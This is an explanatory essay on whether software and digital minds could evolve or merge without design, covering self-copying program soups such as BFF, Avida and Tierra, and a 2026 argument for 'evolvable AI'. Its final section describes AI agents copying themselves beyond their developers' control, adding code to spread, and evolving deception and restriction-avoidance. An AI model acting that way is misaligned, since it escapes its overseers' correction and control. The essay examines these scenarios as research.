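# Whether digital minds could evolve or merge on their own, and what would select against it

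## What it would mean for software to evolve or merge by itself

Evolution changes populations of living things without anyone planning the outcome, and its logic is not limited to them. Programs can copy themselves, the copies can differ, and some copies last longer than others. One question is whether this process could produce a program that nobody wrote and that keeps itself running on the world's computers, and whether such a program could be a mind or become one. Another is whether separate programs or minds could merge into one without anyone arranging it.

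A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI system or an emulated brain (a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain). It may or may not be conscious. A program is self-sustaining if it can keep itself or its lineage running without anyone intending that it should. A payroll system that has run for thirty years does not qualify, because an employer wanted it to run. A computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) might qualify for as long as it keeps spreading after its author has lost interest.

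### The conditions for evolution by natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in this. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

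A program of a hundred instructions that only copies itself into another part of a computer's memory is a replicator, meaning anything that causes copies of itself to be made. Copying alone changes only the number of copies. If an error alters one instruction in a copy, and that copy passes the change on when it copies itself, the population contains inherited variation. If a repair routine restores every new copy from a master file, the variation is lost with the copy that carried it. If the altered program skips a needless step and so copies itself faster, it will leave more descendants than its rivals, and its share of the population will grow. A copy that merely landed on a faster machine would also do well for a while, but its descendants on other machines would have no advantage, so this kind of luck does not build up over generations.

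Speed can matter even when every individual has the same number of offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gave a case that fits programs well, since a program that copies itself and keeps running has in effect split in two. Every individual in the population splits into two of its own type, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. The growth factor per day, λ, solves this equation for each type:

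1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

Here x is age in days, l(x) is the chance of reaching that age, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. In ten days, A grows from one individual to 1,024, and B grows from one to 32. Fitness therefore has to take time into account. It is how many lasting copies an entity leaves compared with its rivals in the same environment.

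Godfrey-Smith also loosened the conditions so that variation need not be random. A program that rewrote its own code on purpose could still be subject to natural selection, though selection might then explain less of the result. Copies need not be exact either, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. Deletion alone is not enough for evolution by natural selection. If a virus scanner removes one variant of a program more often than another, the mix of variants changes, but until the survivors copy themselves this is only culling, which Godfrey-Smith treats as one part of the process.

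None of this requires a living organism. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the faster copiers took over. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that started out equal in number to the original would outnumber it a thousandfold in about forty minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

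### Natural and artificial selection

In natural selection, inherited differences affect which variants survive and get copied, without anyone choosing among them. In artificial selection, someone decides which variants to copy, as a dog breeder does, or an engineer who runs a hundred versions of a program and keeps the ten that score best. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction as unimportant to biological theory, because preference and choice play a key part in many cases that biologists call natural. The distinction is useful in practice for software, because if people do all the selecting, the population stops evolving when they stop, and it may well disappear.

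*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler, appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals, and predicted that machines would eventually dominate the earth. He conceded that they would depend on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of a kind his contemporaries could hardly imagine.

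Butler returned to the concession in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which presents both sides of the argument through a fictional treatise on machines. In the chapter *The Machines—Continued*, an objector says that machines must always remain inferior because any machine that fails to serve people will go extinct. The treatise's fictional writer replies that the servant imperceptibly becomes the master, and that people could no longer survive without their machines. Another objection is that machines have no reproductive system because people have to make them reproduce. The writer answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people may be to machines what the bee is to clover.

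The clover example is a good reply about reproduction, but it doesn't address selection. Manufacturers compare engines and decide which kinds to make more of, which bees don't do with clover. A closer parallel to clover would be a fragment of code that programmers paste from project to project without asking where it came from. People copy it, but nobody has decided that it should outlast its rivals.

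### Von Neumann and the first digital organisms

Butler had no explanation for how a machine could make another of its own kind. The mathematician John von Neumann provided one in the late 1940s. He had to get around an apparent infinite regress. A machine that builds from a plan must contain the plan, so a machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a plan that includes the plan, which includes the plan again, and so on.

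Von Neumann's design has three parts. A constructor, A, builds any machine X when it receives a coded description of X. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller, C, makes B copy the description, makes A build X from it, then attaches the copy to X and releases the pair. If the description is of A, B and C together, the machine builds a copy of itself with its own description. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, say the design escapes the regress by using the description in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a string to copy blindly. Cells use DNA in both ways, which biologists established only after von Neumann had worked out the logic.

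The machine can evolve through errors in its description. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. But if the machine also has a part D that plays no role in reproduction, a change to the description of D produces a machine with an altered D, which passes the alteration on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so.

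Taylor and Dorin note that von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine has no provision for energy or for repairing damage, and that he set aside the question of how the first such machine could come about. The version he worked out in detail, on a grid of simple cells, needed about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified form of it until 1995. An ordinary self-copying program is tiny by comparison because the computer's processor, which people made, does the constructor's work, so the program does not have to build a constructor of its own.

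Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, started with something much simpler. In his first trials, which he drew by hand on graph paper, he filled a row of squares with whole numbers. At each step, a number n copied itself into the square n places to the right, or to the left if it was negative. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number took their place, which served as a mutation. The numbers reproduced and mutated, as Darwin's theory requires, and the population adapted and then stabilized. Barricelli was not satisfied, because he thought the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers."

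So Barricelli changed the rules to let a number reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. In 1953 he moved the work to the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which he used at night, when it was free of defence calculations. Groups of mutually dependent numbers formed there, reproduced as groups and repaired themselves after he deleted some of their members. The groups also had parasites, which are entities that get copied by using another entity's machinery, to its detriment. Taylor and Dorin credit Barricelli with the first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer.

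His numbers were forerunners of the digital organism, a self-copying program that mutates and competes for memory and processor time. The best known examples come from Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reviewed six decades of such work and found that after an initial burst of change, the populations tend to reach a near-stable state in which nothing of a new kind appears. The conditions for natural selection are enough to start evolution, but they do not determine how far it will go.

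In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a title borrowed from Butler, George Dyson (1997) connected Barricelli's experiments to Butler's prophecy. He also drew on a hypothesis of his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, that life began twice, once as metabolism without exact copying and once as copying without metabolism. In George Dyson's analogy, the world's computers supply an "electronic metabolism", which self-copying code has begun to infect. The analogy is suggestive, but it leaves out the people who build and power the computers and delete what they do not want.

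### What "nobody designed it" can mean

A claim that software arose without deliberate human design may concern the first replicator, its later history, or the world in which it runs.

An undesigned origin means that nobody wrote the first replicator, which arose by accident from code that did something else or did nothing. Researchers have looked for such accidents in soups, which are populations of short programs that run on and overwrite one another. Undirected evolution requires only that nobody steers the first replicator's descendants, even if someone wrote the replicator itself. Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand and left the rest to mutation and competition. An AI system that a company had trained, and that later copied itself beyond the company's control, would also have a designed origin, but its later evolution could still be undirected.

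Software never runs in an undesigned environment. People designed the processors, instruction sets, operating systems and networks, and people keep them powered.

How much weight this deserves depends on how much of the copying the environment does. In a later chapter, *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin point out that reproduction always involves both a structure and its surroundings, and that the more of the work the surroundings do, the simpler the structure can be. Barricelli's first numbers are the extreme case, because his rule did all the copying. Anyone who reports that replicators appeared spontaneously in a computer therefore needs to explain what the rules already provided. Taylor reports the argument that a programmer always has to fix some aspects of reproduction in advance, and replies that how much has to be fixed depends on how the system separates organism from environment.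 Living things also depend on their surroundings, but chemistry, unlike a computer, doesn't need people to maintain it and can't be switched off.

### From a replicator to a mind

Something can replicate without forming a self-sustaining lineage. A short program that copies its own file is a replicator, but it stops copying when the disk is full. Spiegelman's RNA copied itself only while the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the building blocks. Gerald Joyce defined life for NASA as "a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution", a definition that the biochemist Ellington (2012) quotes and finds somewhat circular. Software could be self-sustaining without being capable of Darwinian evolution, or the reverse.

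A lasting lineage need not be intelligent. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years without anything most people would call a mind. Selection can reward problem-solving where it affects survival, and Barricelli tested this in 1959 and 1960 by making his number-organisms play a simple board game for each contested square. According to Taylor and Dorin, the share of organisms that played with any skill at all increased in several runs. Other runs showed no increase, and in at least one a parasite disrupted further progress. The organisms could improve only at the game, because Barricelli had given them nothing else to get better at. Intelligence also does not give a program the ability to copy itself, so a program that plays chess brilliantly may have no means of making another chess program.

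Consciousness is a separate question. A treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* warns that although present machines have little consciousness, they may still develop more, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. That is a reason not to rule out conscious machines, but it gives no reason to think that a particular machine is conscious. Neither does a program's success at copying itself or solving problems.

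Whether replicators arise easily, whether they last, whether they become intelligent and whether they become conscious are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A digital mind also doesn't have to develop in that order. People might build one directly, and it might begin to copy itself only afterwards.

### What merging could mean

Programs can merge by combining their code. The result is a new program with parts from both parents, and the parents may keep running as before. Barricelli's organisms merged this way when they exchanged numbers, and Dyson quotes his finding that most of the new varieties able to expand came from crossing, even though mutations were much more frequent.

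Agents can also come to act as one unit while their code stays separate. Butler's treatise describes any complicated machine as "a city or society" whose members each have their own breeders, and a group of AI systems that divide up a task would fit that description. What biologists call a transition in individuality requires more than acting together. Formerly independent replicators must come to reproduce as one unit, as single cells did when they gave rise to multicellular bodies. Taylor observes that this cannot happen in a virtual world whose programmer has fixed the form an organism takes.

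The parts of a unit that reproduces as a whole can still compete with one another. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus*, probably a form of mitochondrion (the part of a cell that releases energy). Selection among the particles within a fungus favours the mutant, which multiplies at the expense of the normal form, but selection among fungi works against it because a fungus that contains only the mutant dies. A group of merged programs could have the same problem if a component copied itself faster to the detriment of the rest.

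Two minds would become one subject only if a single point of view replaced their two. Shared code and smooth cooperation do not establish that this has happened. The members of a string quartet coordinate to within a fraction of a second and remain four people. Even if two digital minds pooled all their memories, it could remain an open question whether one subject was remembering or two.

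## The view that self-copying programs arise without a designer

Von Neumann set aside the question of how the first self-copying machine could arise, and Ray avoided it in Tierra by writing the first self-copying program himself. Some researchers think that if enough short programs run on one another for long enough, a few will become replicators, even if nobody writes the first one or rewards programs that come close. The best evidence for this view is *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), in which a team at Google and the University of Chicago filled a computer's memory with random bytes and ran them as programs. In many runs, self-copying code eventually filled the memory.

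### A soup of random programs

Most of the experiments used BFF, the team's extension of Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible values of a byte are instructions. The rest do nothing when the computer reaches them, but they can serve as data, and the value zero is used to end loops.

BFF's ten instructions act on two markers, called heads, each of which points at a position in memory. Four instructions move one of the heads a place to the left or right. Two add one to the byte under the first head or subtract one from it, and two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The last two are an opening and a closing bracket, which form a loop. At the closing bracket, the computer goes back to the opening one unless the first head points at a zero. Unlike Brainfuck, BFF keeps a program and its data in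 the same memory, so a program can rewrite itself and whatever lies next to it.

A soup contains 2^17, or 131,072, such programs, and at the start every byte is random. Each round, or epoch, goes like this:

1. The computer sorts programs into random pairs.
2. It joins the two programs of a pair end to end, which gives a string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters.
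4. It cuts the string in half and puts both halves back into the soup in their new state.

In most runs, bytes also mutated at random at a rate of 0.024%. The number of programs stayed constant, and there was no fitness function, meaning no formula that scored programs to determine which to keep. A program disappeared only when mutation or running code overwrote it. If a replicator arose, it multiplied by writing itself over its partners.

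### One self-copying program

The team took a replicator from one of its runs and replaced all the bytes that did nothing with blanks. This left eight instructions at the front and the same eight in reverse order at the back, so the program was a palindrome. The team then joined it to a string of zeros and ran the pair.

Both heads start at the first byte. The first head reads and the second writes. The working part of the program is a loop with four steps:

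1. Move the write head one place to the left. The first time, this takes it round to the far end of the joined string, which is the last byte of the partner.
2. Copy the byte under the read head to the write head's position.
3. Move the read head one place to the right.
4. Go back to the first step, unless the read head points at a zero.

After 64 passes, the program has written itself backwards over its entire partner. A palindrome is the same in both directions, so the partner is now an exact copy, with a working loop at its front. The loop keeps running because the program contains no zeros. The read head moves into the new copy and the write head moves into the original, where it rewrites the bytes already there until time runs out.

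All this requires the replicator to come first in the pair. Half the time it comes second, so the other program runs first and may destroy it.

### How often replicators took over

Replicators are hard to recognise because they may copy only part of themselves or copy themselves to a slightly different position. In 2024 the team therefore looked for takeovers, using a measure of how repetitive the soup had become, which they called high-order entropy. It is the average information per byte, calculated from how often each byte value occurs, minus the length of the soup's shortest description divided by the number of bytes in the soup. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so the team used the soup's compressed size instead.

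For random bytes, both quantities are about 8 bits, so the difference is close to zero. If the soup consisted of copies of one program whose 64 bytes were all different, the first quantity would be 6 bits and the second would be close to zero, because a compressor needs to store the program only once. The difference would be about 6. The team treated a difference of 1 as the sign that replicators had come to dominate.

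It compared four kinds of run, with a thousand runs of each.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% (3 runs) |
| Random plus one working replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs tested whether chance could explain the takeovers, since one of the 131,072 random programs might be a replicator from the start, and 128 epochs is long enough for it to spread. In the seeded runs, a single replicator succeeded about one time in five, so the three takeovers in the short runs suggest that around 14 of the thousand soups had a replicator at the start or soon after. That is far too few to explain the 400 or so takeovers in the long runs. Mutation can't explain them either, since takeovers were slightly more common without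 it, which surprised the team. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arose because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

Evolution continued after the first replicator appeared. In one run, the team traced copying by giving every byte a tag that was copied along with it. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, but it could not handle zeros, which end loops, and a period of what the team calls "zero-poisoning" followed. Then a new family of replicators took over the soup, presumably one whose copying did not fail at zeros. This is only one run, but it is a clear case of natural selection in a population that began without a replicator.

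The team also laid programs out on a grid, where each could interact only with close neighbours. In a well-mixed soup of n programs, a successful replicator typically takes over at least half of them in about log n epochs. On a square grid, this takes a number of epochs proportional to the square root of n, because the replicator can spread only at the edges of the area its copies occupy. The slower spread gave different replicators time to coexist and compete.

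### Other languages, and one where nothing arose

Replicators also arose in Forth, a family of languages whose instructions work on a stack of stored values. They took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. This result is less impressive because a single byte can copy itself in the team's version of Forth. One instruction copies a byte to the position 64 places further on, which is the length of a program. When that instruction is at the start of a pair of programs and runs on an empty stack, it copies itself to the start of the second program. Programs that copied all 64 bytes developed from these single-byte replicators.

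Replicators were harder to produce when the team replaced the separate programs with one long stretch of memory. Two adapted versions of the same Forth produced none, although a hand-written replicator filled the memory and persisted once it was placed there. With a different instruction set, replicators that could spread widely appeared after roughly 180 billion steps, about a minute of computing. The team did not find an instruction set that worked in both layouts without changes.

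The results with the Z80 are stronger evidence, because the Z80 is a commercial processor from the 1970s that was not designed for artificial life. The team ran a grid of random 16-byte programs on a simulated Z80. The earliest replicators used the stack, which the simulator placed at the end of the joined memory, so a program that stored values there wrote into its neighbour. Later replicators used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory, and usually displaced the earlier replicators. Runs on the Intel 8080, a related processor, produced replicators made of a repeated two-byte sequence.

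SUBLEQ gave the opposite result. This language has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, it can carry out any computation. The shortest replicator the team wrote in it was 60 bytes long, and the shortest in a variant called RSUBLEQ4 was 25. When they put one of these replicators into a soup, it often took over quickly, but none arose in soups that started from random bytes, which were still almost completely random after billions of executions.

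A language can allow replicators and still be very unlikely to produce one, and computing power alone does not even guarantee that replicators are possible. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed local rule, which can perform any computation but cannot support replication of any interesting kind. Its computing elements leave marks on the cells they pass, and an element halts when it runs into another's marks. Each can compute in its own stretch of cells but can't create or recruit another.

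### The odds of finding a replicator by chance

The length of the shortest replicator gives a first estimate of the odds that one appears by chance. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular 25-byte string is 256^−25, or about 10^−60. By comparison, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) reports one replicator for every 2.9 × 10^7 random BFF programs tested.

The figure of 10^−60 is only a lower bound on the chance of finding a replicator in RSUBLEQ4, because other strings may also copy themselves, including some that no one has thought of. Some of the 25 bytes may be able to change without stopping the program from copying itself. A program in the soup also has 39 other bytes, many of which could probably take any value.

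Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, gave the general rule. If N is the number of possible sequences of some length and N_e is the number that work, the chance of hitting a working one is

P = N_e / N = D^(−I)

where D is the number of symbols in the alphabet and I is the information a working sequence needs, counted in symbols. The length of the sequence does not appear in the last expression. Suppose a string of letters could replicate whenever it contained the word "origins". A random string of a thousand letters would then have a much better chance than 26^−1000, because only seven of its letters have to be right.

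Adami and LaBar tested how often self-copying programs arise by chance in Avida, a system of digital organisms with 26 instructions. People had written a standard Avida replicator that was 15 instructions long. If it were the only replicator of that length, a random program would have a chance of about 6 × 10^−22 of matching it, and a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. They tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators. The estimate based on one exact string was too low by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

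The gap is even larger in BFF. The tidied-up palindrome needs 16 particular bytes, so its odds would be about 3 × 10^−39, but the measured rate in a slightly different dialect of BFF is about 3 × 10^−8, which is 31 orders of magnitude higher. If the gap were the same size in RSUBLEQ4, the chance per program would rise from 10^−60 to about 10^−29. A computer that had tested a billion programs a second since the beginning of the universe would probably still not have found a replicator. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason for the gap to be the same size in both languages, but it suggests that the failure in SUBLEQ was more than bad luck.

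The exact odds that a random program can copy itself are known for very short Avida programs. C G, LaBar and colleagues (*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, 2017) tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible eight-instruction programs and found 914 replicators, or about one in 230 million. They found none among the 8 billion seven-instruction programs. C G and Adami (*Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, 2021) tested all 5.4 trillion nine-instruction programs and found 36,171 replicators, or about one in 150 million.

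These odds depend heavily on what the instructions do. All 914 of the shortest replicators contain the same three, which copy an instruction, set aside memory for an offspring and split it off. Adami and LaBar point out that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find. The one-byte copier in Forth comes close to that.

### The 2026 correction

With the measure used in 2024, the team could tell when replicators had taken over, but not when the first one appeared. In one run, they found that moment by tagging the bytes. The measure also missed any replicator that arose and then died out. By 2026 the Google group had built a detector that tests programs directly. Knierim and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, used it to ask whether the soup is especially good at producing replicators.

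The detector pairs a program with random noise, runs the pair, and takes the bytes where the noise was as the next generation. It repeats this for five generations in several separate chains and compares the results. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes come out the same reliably enough. The threshold of 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but results changed little for any value above about 20.

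With this the group could compare the soup with simply making up programs at random. It tried several ways of choosing the random bytes.

| Method | Programs tested per replicator | Compared with the soup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BFF soup | 5 × 10^6 | |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 | 6 times slower |
| Random, bytes as frequent as those the soup writes before a takeover | 1.7 × 10^6 | 3 times faster |
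| Random, half instructions and half other bytes | 4.5 × 10^5 | 11 times faster |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 9.4 × 10^4 | 53 times faster |

The value 64 helps because the two heads can more easily start exactly one program length apart, and then no code has to line them up. The last column is calculated from the counts. Knierim and colleagues give the last two advantages as 10 and 25. The 25 would be about right if the soup's total were 2.5 million interactions, each producing two programs to test, so they may have confused interactions with programs.

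Generating a new program from scratch changes many more bytes than one interaction in the soup does, so the group also tried changing only a small share of the bytes at each step. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing and all values were equally likely, finding a replicator took 9.5 × 10^8 programs, nearly 200 times as many as in the soup. With the best weighting, it took 1.9 × 10^6, still fewer than in the soup.

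The soup is therefore much better than slow, unweighted mutation and worse than mutation with well-chosen weights. The people who chose the best weights knew which bytes were instructions, while the soup had no such help. Its weighting was crude, little more than an even choice between instructions and everything else, but it was enough. Adami and LaBar had found the same effect in Avida a decade earlier. When they drew instructions in the proportions found in their 58 replicators, the yield rose 250-fold, to 14,495 per billion. They noted that chemical building blocks also form at unequal rates, which could make an origin of life more likely in some places than in others.

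The correction does not weaken the claim that replicators arise without a designer. If anything, it suggests they arise more easily than it had seemed, since in BFF they appear even when programs never interact. It does undercut the idea that interaction between programs plays a special role in creating them, the most striking part of the 2024 result.

According to PodRocket's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, a listing for a talk by Agüera y Arcas, the talk's central claim is that evolutionary novelty comes more from the merging of simpler entities than from mutation. The listing also reports a proof that blocking deep trees of such mergers "prevents the transition entirely". Knierim and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their detector. They counted a merger whenever a program copied, in one stretch, at least two bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers can build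 on earlier mergers and so form a tree, and the group cancelled any interaction that would have made the tree deeper or wider than a set limit.

Replicators still appeared, and a limit as low as 2 only slowed them down. Even when the group forbade all copying, so that programs could alter bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over. The transition in the earlier claim was a takeover, so the observation stands, but it no longer shows that replicators must form from smaller pieces that merged.

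Finding a replicator is also a small part of the problem. In a soup of the 2024 size, 2.5 million interactions take about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 takeovers happened after hundreds or thousands of epochs, and 60% of runs had none. Unlike the earlier dialect, the later one has a copy instruction that moves the read head automatically, which probably makes copying loops easier to form. But replicators that appear and then die out may well account for some of the gap.

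### After the first replicator

An earlier system, Coreworld, had shown how far such a population might develop before it stalled. In *Core-Evolution* (1989), Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues based it on the game Core War, in which players write programs that try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. It had one circular memory of 3,584 instructions and up to 220 points of execution at once. Copying sometimes introduced errors, new points of execution appeared at random, and each region of memory could support only a limited amount of activity.

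In some runs, a mixture of two instructions, MOV and SPL, took over large parts of the memory. MOV copies an instruction to another place, and SPL starts a new point of execution. Together they kept producing more copies of both instructions and more points of execution to run them. The mixture had no fixed sequence and never made an exact copy of itself, but it grew as it moved, and the noise hardly affected it. Programs designed by people, including ones from Core War tournaments, were too brittle and died out after some generations.

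Rasmussen and colleagues reported that the evolution went through a few distinct stages and then stopped. They had also helped with the first stage by starting the most interesting runs with a hand-written replicator, whose broken remains served as copying loops. Other runs ended with the memory full of a single useless instruction and most of the activity stuck in place.

The Avida searches suggest that a lineage's prospects can depend on which replicator arises first. The 914 shortest replicators fall into two families that copy themselves by different methods, and no chain of single mutations through other replicators of that length connects the two. C G and colleagues let each replicator evolve separately in a setting that rewarded simple logical operations with extra processor time. Nearly all evolved to copy faster, but only members of one family evolved the ability to perform any of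 the operations. When all 914 competed in the same population, one of just three replicators, all from that family, was the ancestor of the eventual winner in about 65% of the runs. So the best replicators can win out if replicators are common, but a population may be stuck with a poor one if they are rare.

In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues went further and got copying and problem-solving to arise together, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided them among 32 grids, and gave each grid a polynomial, such as n² + n. Before a program could interact with a neighbour, the system tested whether it could compute the polynomial's value for three random inputs. A program that passed interacted with a probability near 1, reduced if it was slow, while one that failed interacted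 with a probability of 0.3.

Passing the test only gave a program more chances to run alongside another one, and a program without code for copying itself gained no offspring from them. Over a million epochs, programs nevertheless evolved that could both pass the test and copy themselves.

The first replicators to spread were long chains of paired instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes of a program. They had no room for anything else, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instruction. Their copying code could be as short as four bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems began to rise. They also survived mutation better and would have taken over even without problems to solve, though more slowly. When the team disabled the block-copy instruction, programs evolved a loop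 that copied one byte at a time. This loop regularly took over when there were problems to solve, but without them it had not finished taking over after ten million epochs.

Programs needed some contact between the grids to solve harder formulas. When the grids were completely separate, programs solved only the simplest formulas, which were linear. When 5% of pairings could cross between grids, solutions to easy problems spread to other grids and became starting points for harder ones, up to cubic formulas.

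This is the best evidence so far that a soup can produce something more than copying, but the experiment required more help than the 2024 soup. Cicala's team chose the problems and decided how much a correct answer was worth, which brings the experiment closer to artificial selection, even though no one picked out individual programs to copy. Programs also solved more of the harder arithmetic problems when the system copied them than when they had to evolve their own means of reproduction, although having to evolve it made their evolutionary routes more varied.

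### What the designers supplied

In all of these experiments, people wrote the rules, and those rules accounted for much of the result. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares BFF's replicators to Barricelli's number-organisms, since both arise from local rules without anyone designing them. It notes that BFF relies on a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions. Cotler and colleagues also point out that, in von Neumann's terms, the host system supplies the constructor.

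The most obvious help came from built-in copy instructions. Two of BFF's ten instructions copy a byte, Avida has special instructions for copying and dividing, and the Z80 can copy a block of memory with a single instruction. Programs could also write freely to memory. In the soups this included the partner's memory, so a replicator never had to find space or get past any defence.

Every program in a BFF soup is also guaranteed regular turns on the processor, however useless it is, and most mistakes do no lasting harm. BFF skips bytes that are not instructions. In the Z80 experiments, any write outside the joined memory wrapped round to a position inside it, so random code could not cause a memory error.

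SUBLEQ soups had the same shared memory and guaranteed turns but produced no replicators. Avida's programs copied themselves into newly allocated space instead of over a neighbour, and random searches still found replicators. Of the three kinds of help, a short way of copying therefore seems to matter most for getting a first replicator. Ordinary processors already provide one because programmers constantly need to move data. But an ordinary computer does not run stray bytes just because they are in its memory, and its operating system normally stops one program from writing into another's memory.

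## The view that AI systems could start evolving outside human control

If people build the first replicator, it does not have to arise by chance. A language model is a large file of numbers that any suitable computer can copy exactly, and developers already give some models the means to run programs, use cloud services and rewrite their own instructions. Several researchers think that systems of this kind could begin to evolve with nobody in charge. People would have designed the first replicator, but not its later evolution.

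In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI systems could start evolving outside human control. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The three think current ways of building AI may soon lead to such systems.

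### What would be copied and selected

A bacterium passes on its traits mainly through its DNA. An AI system has several parts that could play the same role. Its weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Its system prompt contains the standing instructions it reads before each task. Developers also make adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that change a model's behaviour, and they merge models by combining their weights. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think changes to any of these could pass from one version to the next.

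Suppose a programmer downloads a model whose weights are public, trains an adapter that makes it better at writing code, and publishes the result. Other people download this version more often than competing versions, and some of them modify it again. These versions meet Lewontin's conditions, even though people do all the copying and most of the choosing.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, although its environment has to supply the execution, training and sampling, much as a cell supplies the machinery that a virus uses. The paper also describes how a lineage can stop evolving once it copies itself perfectly.

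### Adding code that already works

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI systems would have much better sources of change than living things do. A bacterium can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene that a quite different lineage has already evolved, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. An AI system might do something similar with software. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* argues that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find the code and add it.

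In plug-and-play evolution, an AI agent would add ready-made code to itself and pass it on to its copies. For example, an agent might be able to copy itself only to computers with a great deal of memory. A compression routine could remove that limit, but random changes to the agent's code would have a negligible chance of producing one and would nearly always break the agent. An agent built on a language model could instead recognise the problem, then find and install a published routine, which all its later copies would have too. It could also write what it learned during its lifetime into the weights or prompts that its copies inherit. Animals cannot pass on acquired traits through their genes, so a cyclist's children do not inherit the leg strength gained from training.

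Mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI that designs its descendants would change them in a strongly directed way. This difference is large enough that Harris (2026) built a separate model for AI evolution in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Language models can almost certainly find code and add it, since programmers use them for this. Borrowing also helped in the soups of Cicala and colleagues, where programs solved harder formulas when some code could cross between populations. But the plug-and-play argument works only if the borrowed code helps the borrower leave more copies. A coding agent normally adds whatever its task requires, such as a better spreadsheet function, and that won't help the agent spread. Either the system must already be trying to survive and replicate, or systems that happen to borrow the right code must outlast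 the others. In the first case, most of the improvement would come from the system's own planning.

### From breeding to an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe two ways in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. This already happens in programs such as Promptbreeder, which improves prompts by repeatedly varying them and keeping those that work best. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and variants become more common simply because they spread, persist, take resources or avoid restrictions.

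They expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, based partly on evidence from digital organisms. According to The Brighter Side, some of Tierra's programs evolved into parasites that skipped the computationally demanding copying steps and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts became resistant, parasites of the parasites appeared, and cheats later invaded the cooperative forms. Nobody had designed these behaviours, but Tierra made parasitism easy by letting programs run one another's code.

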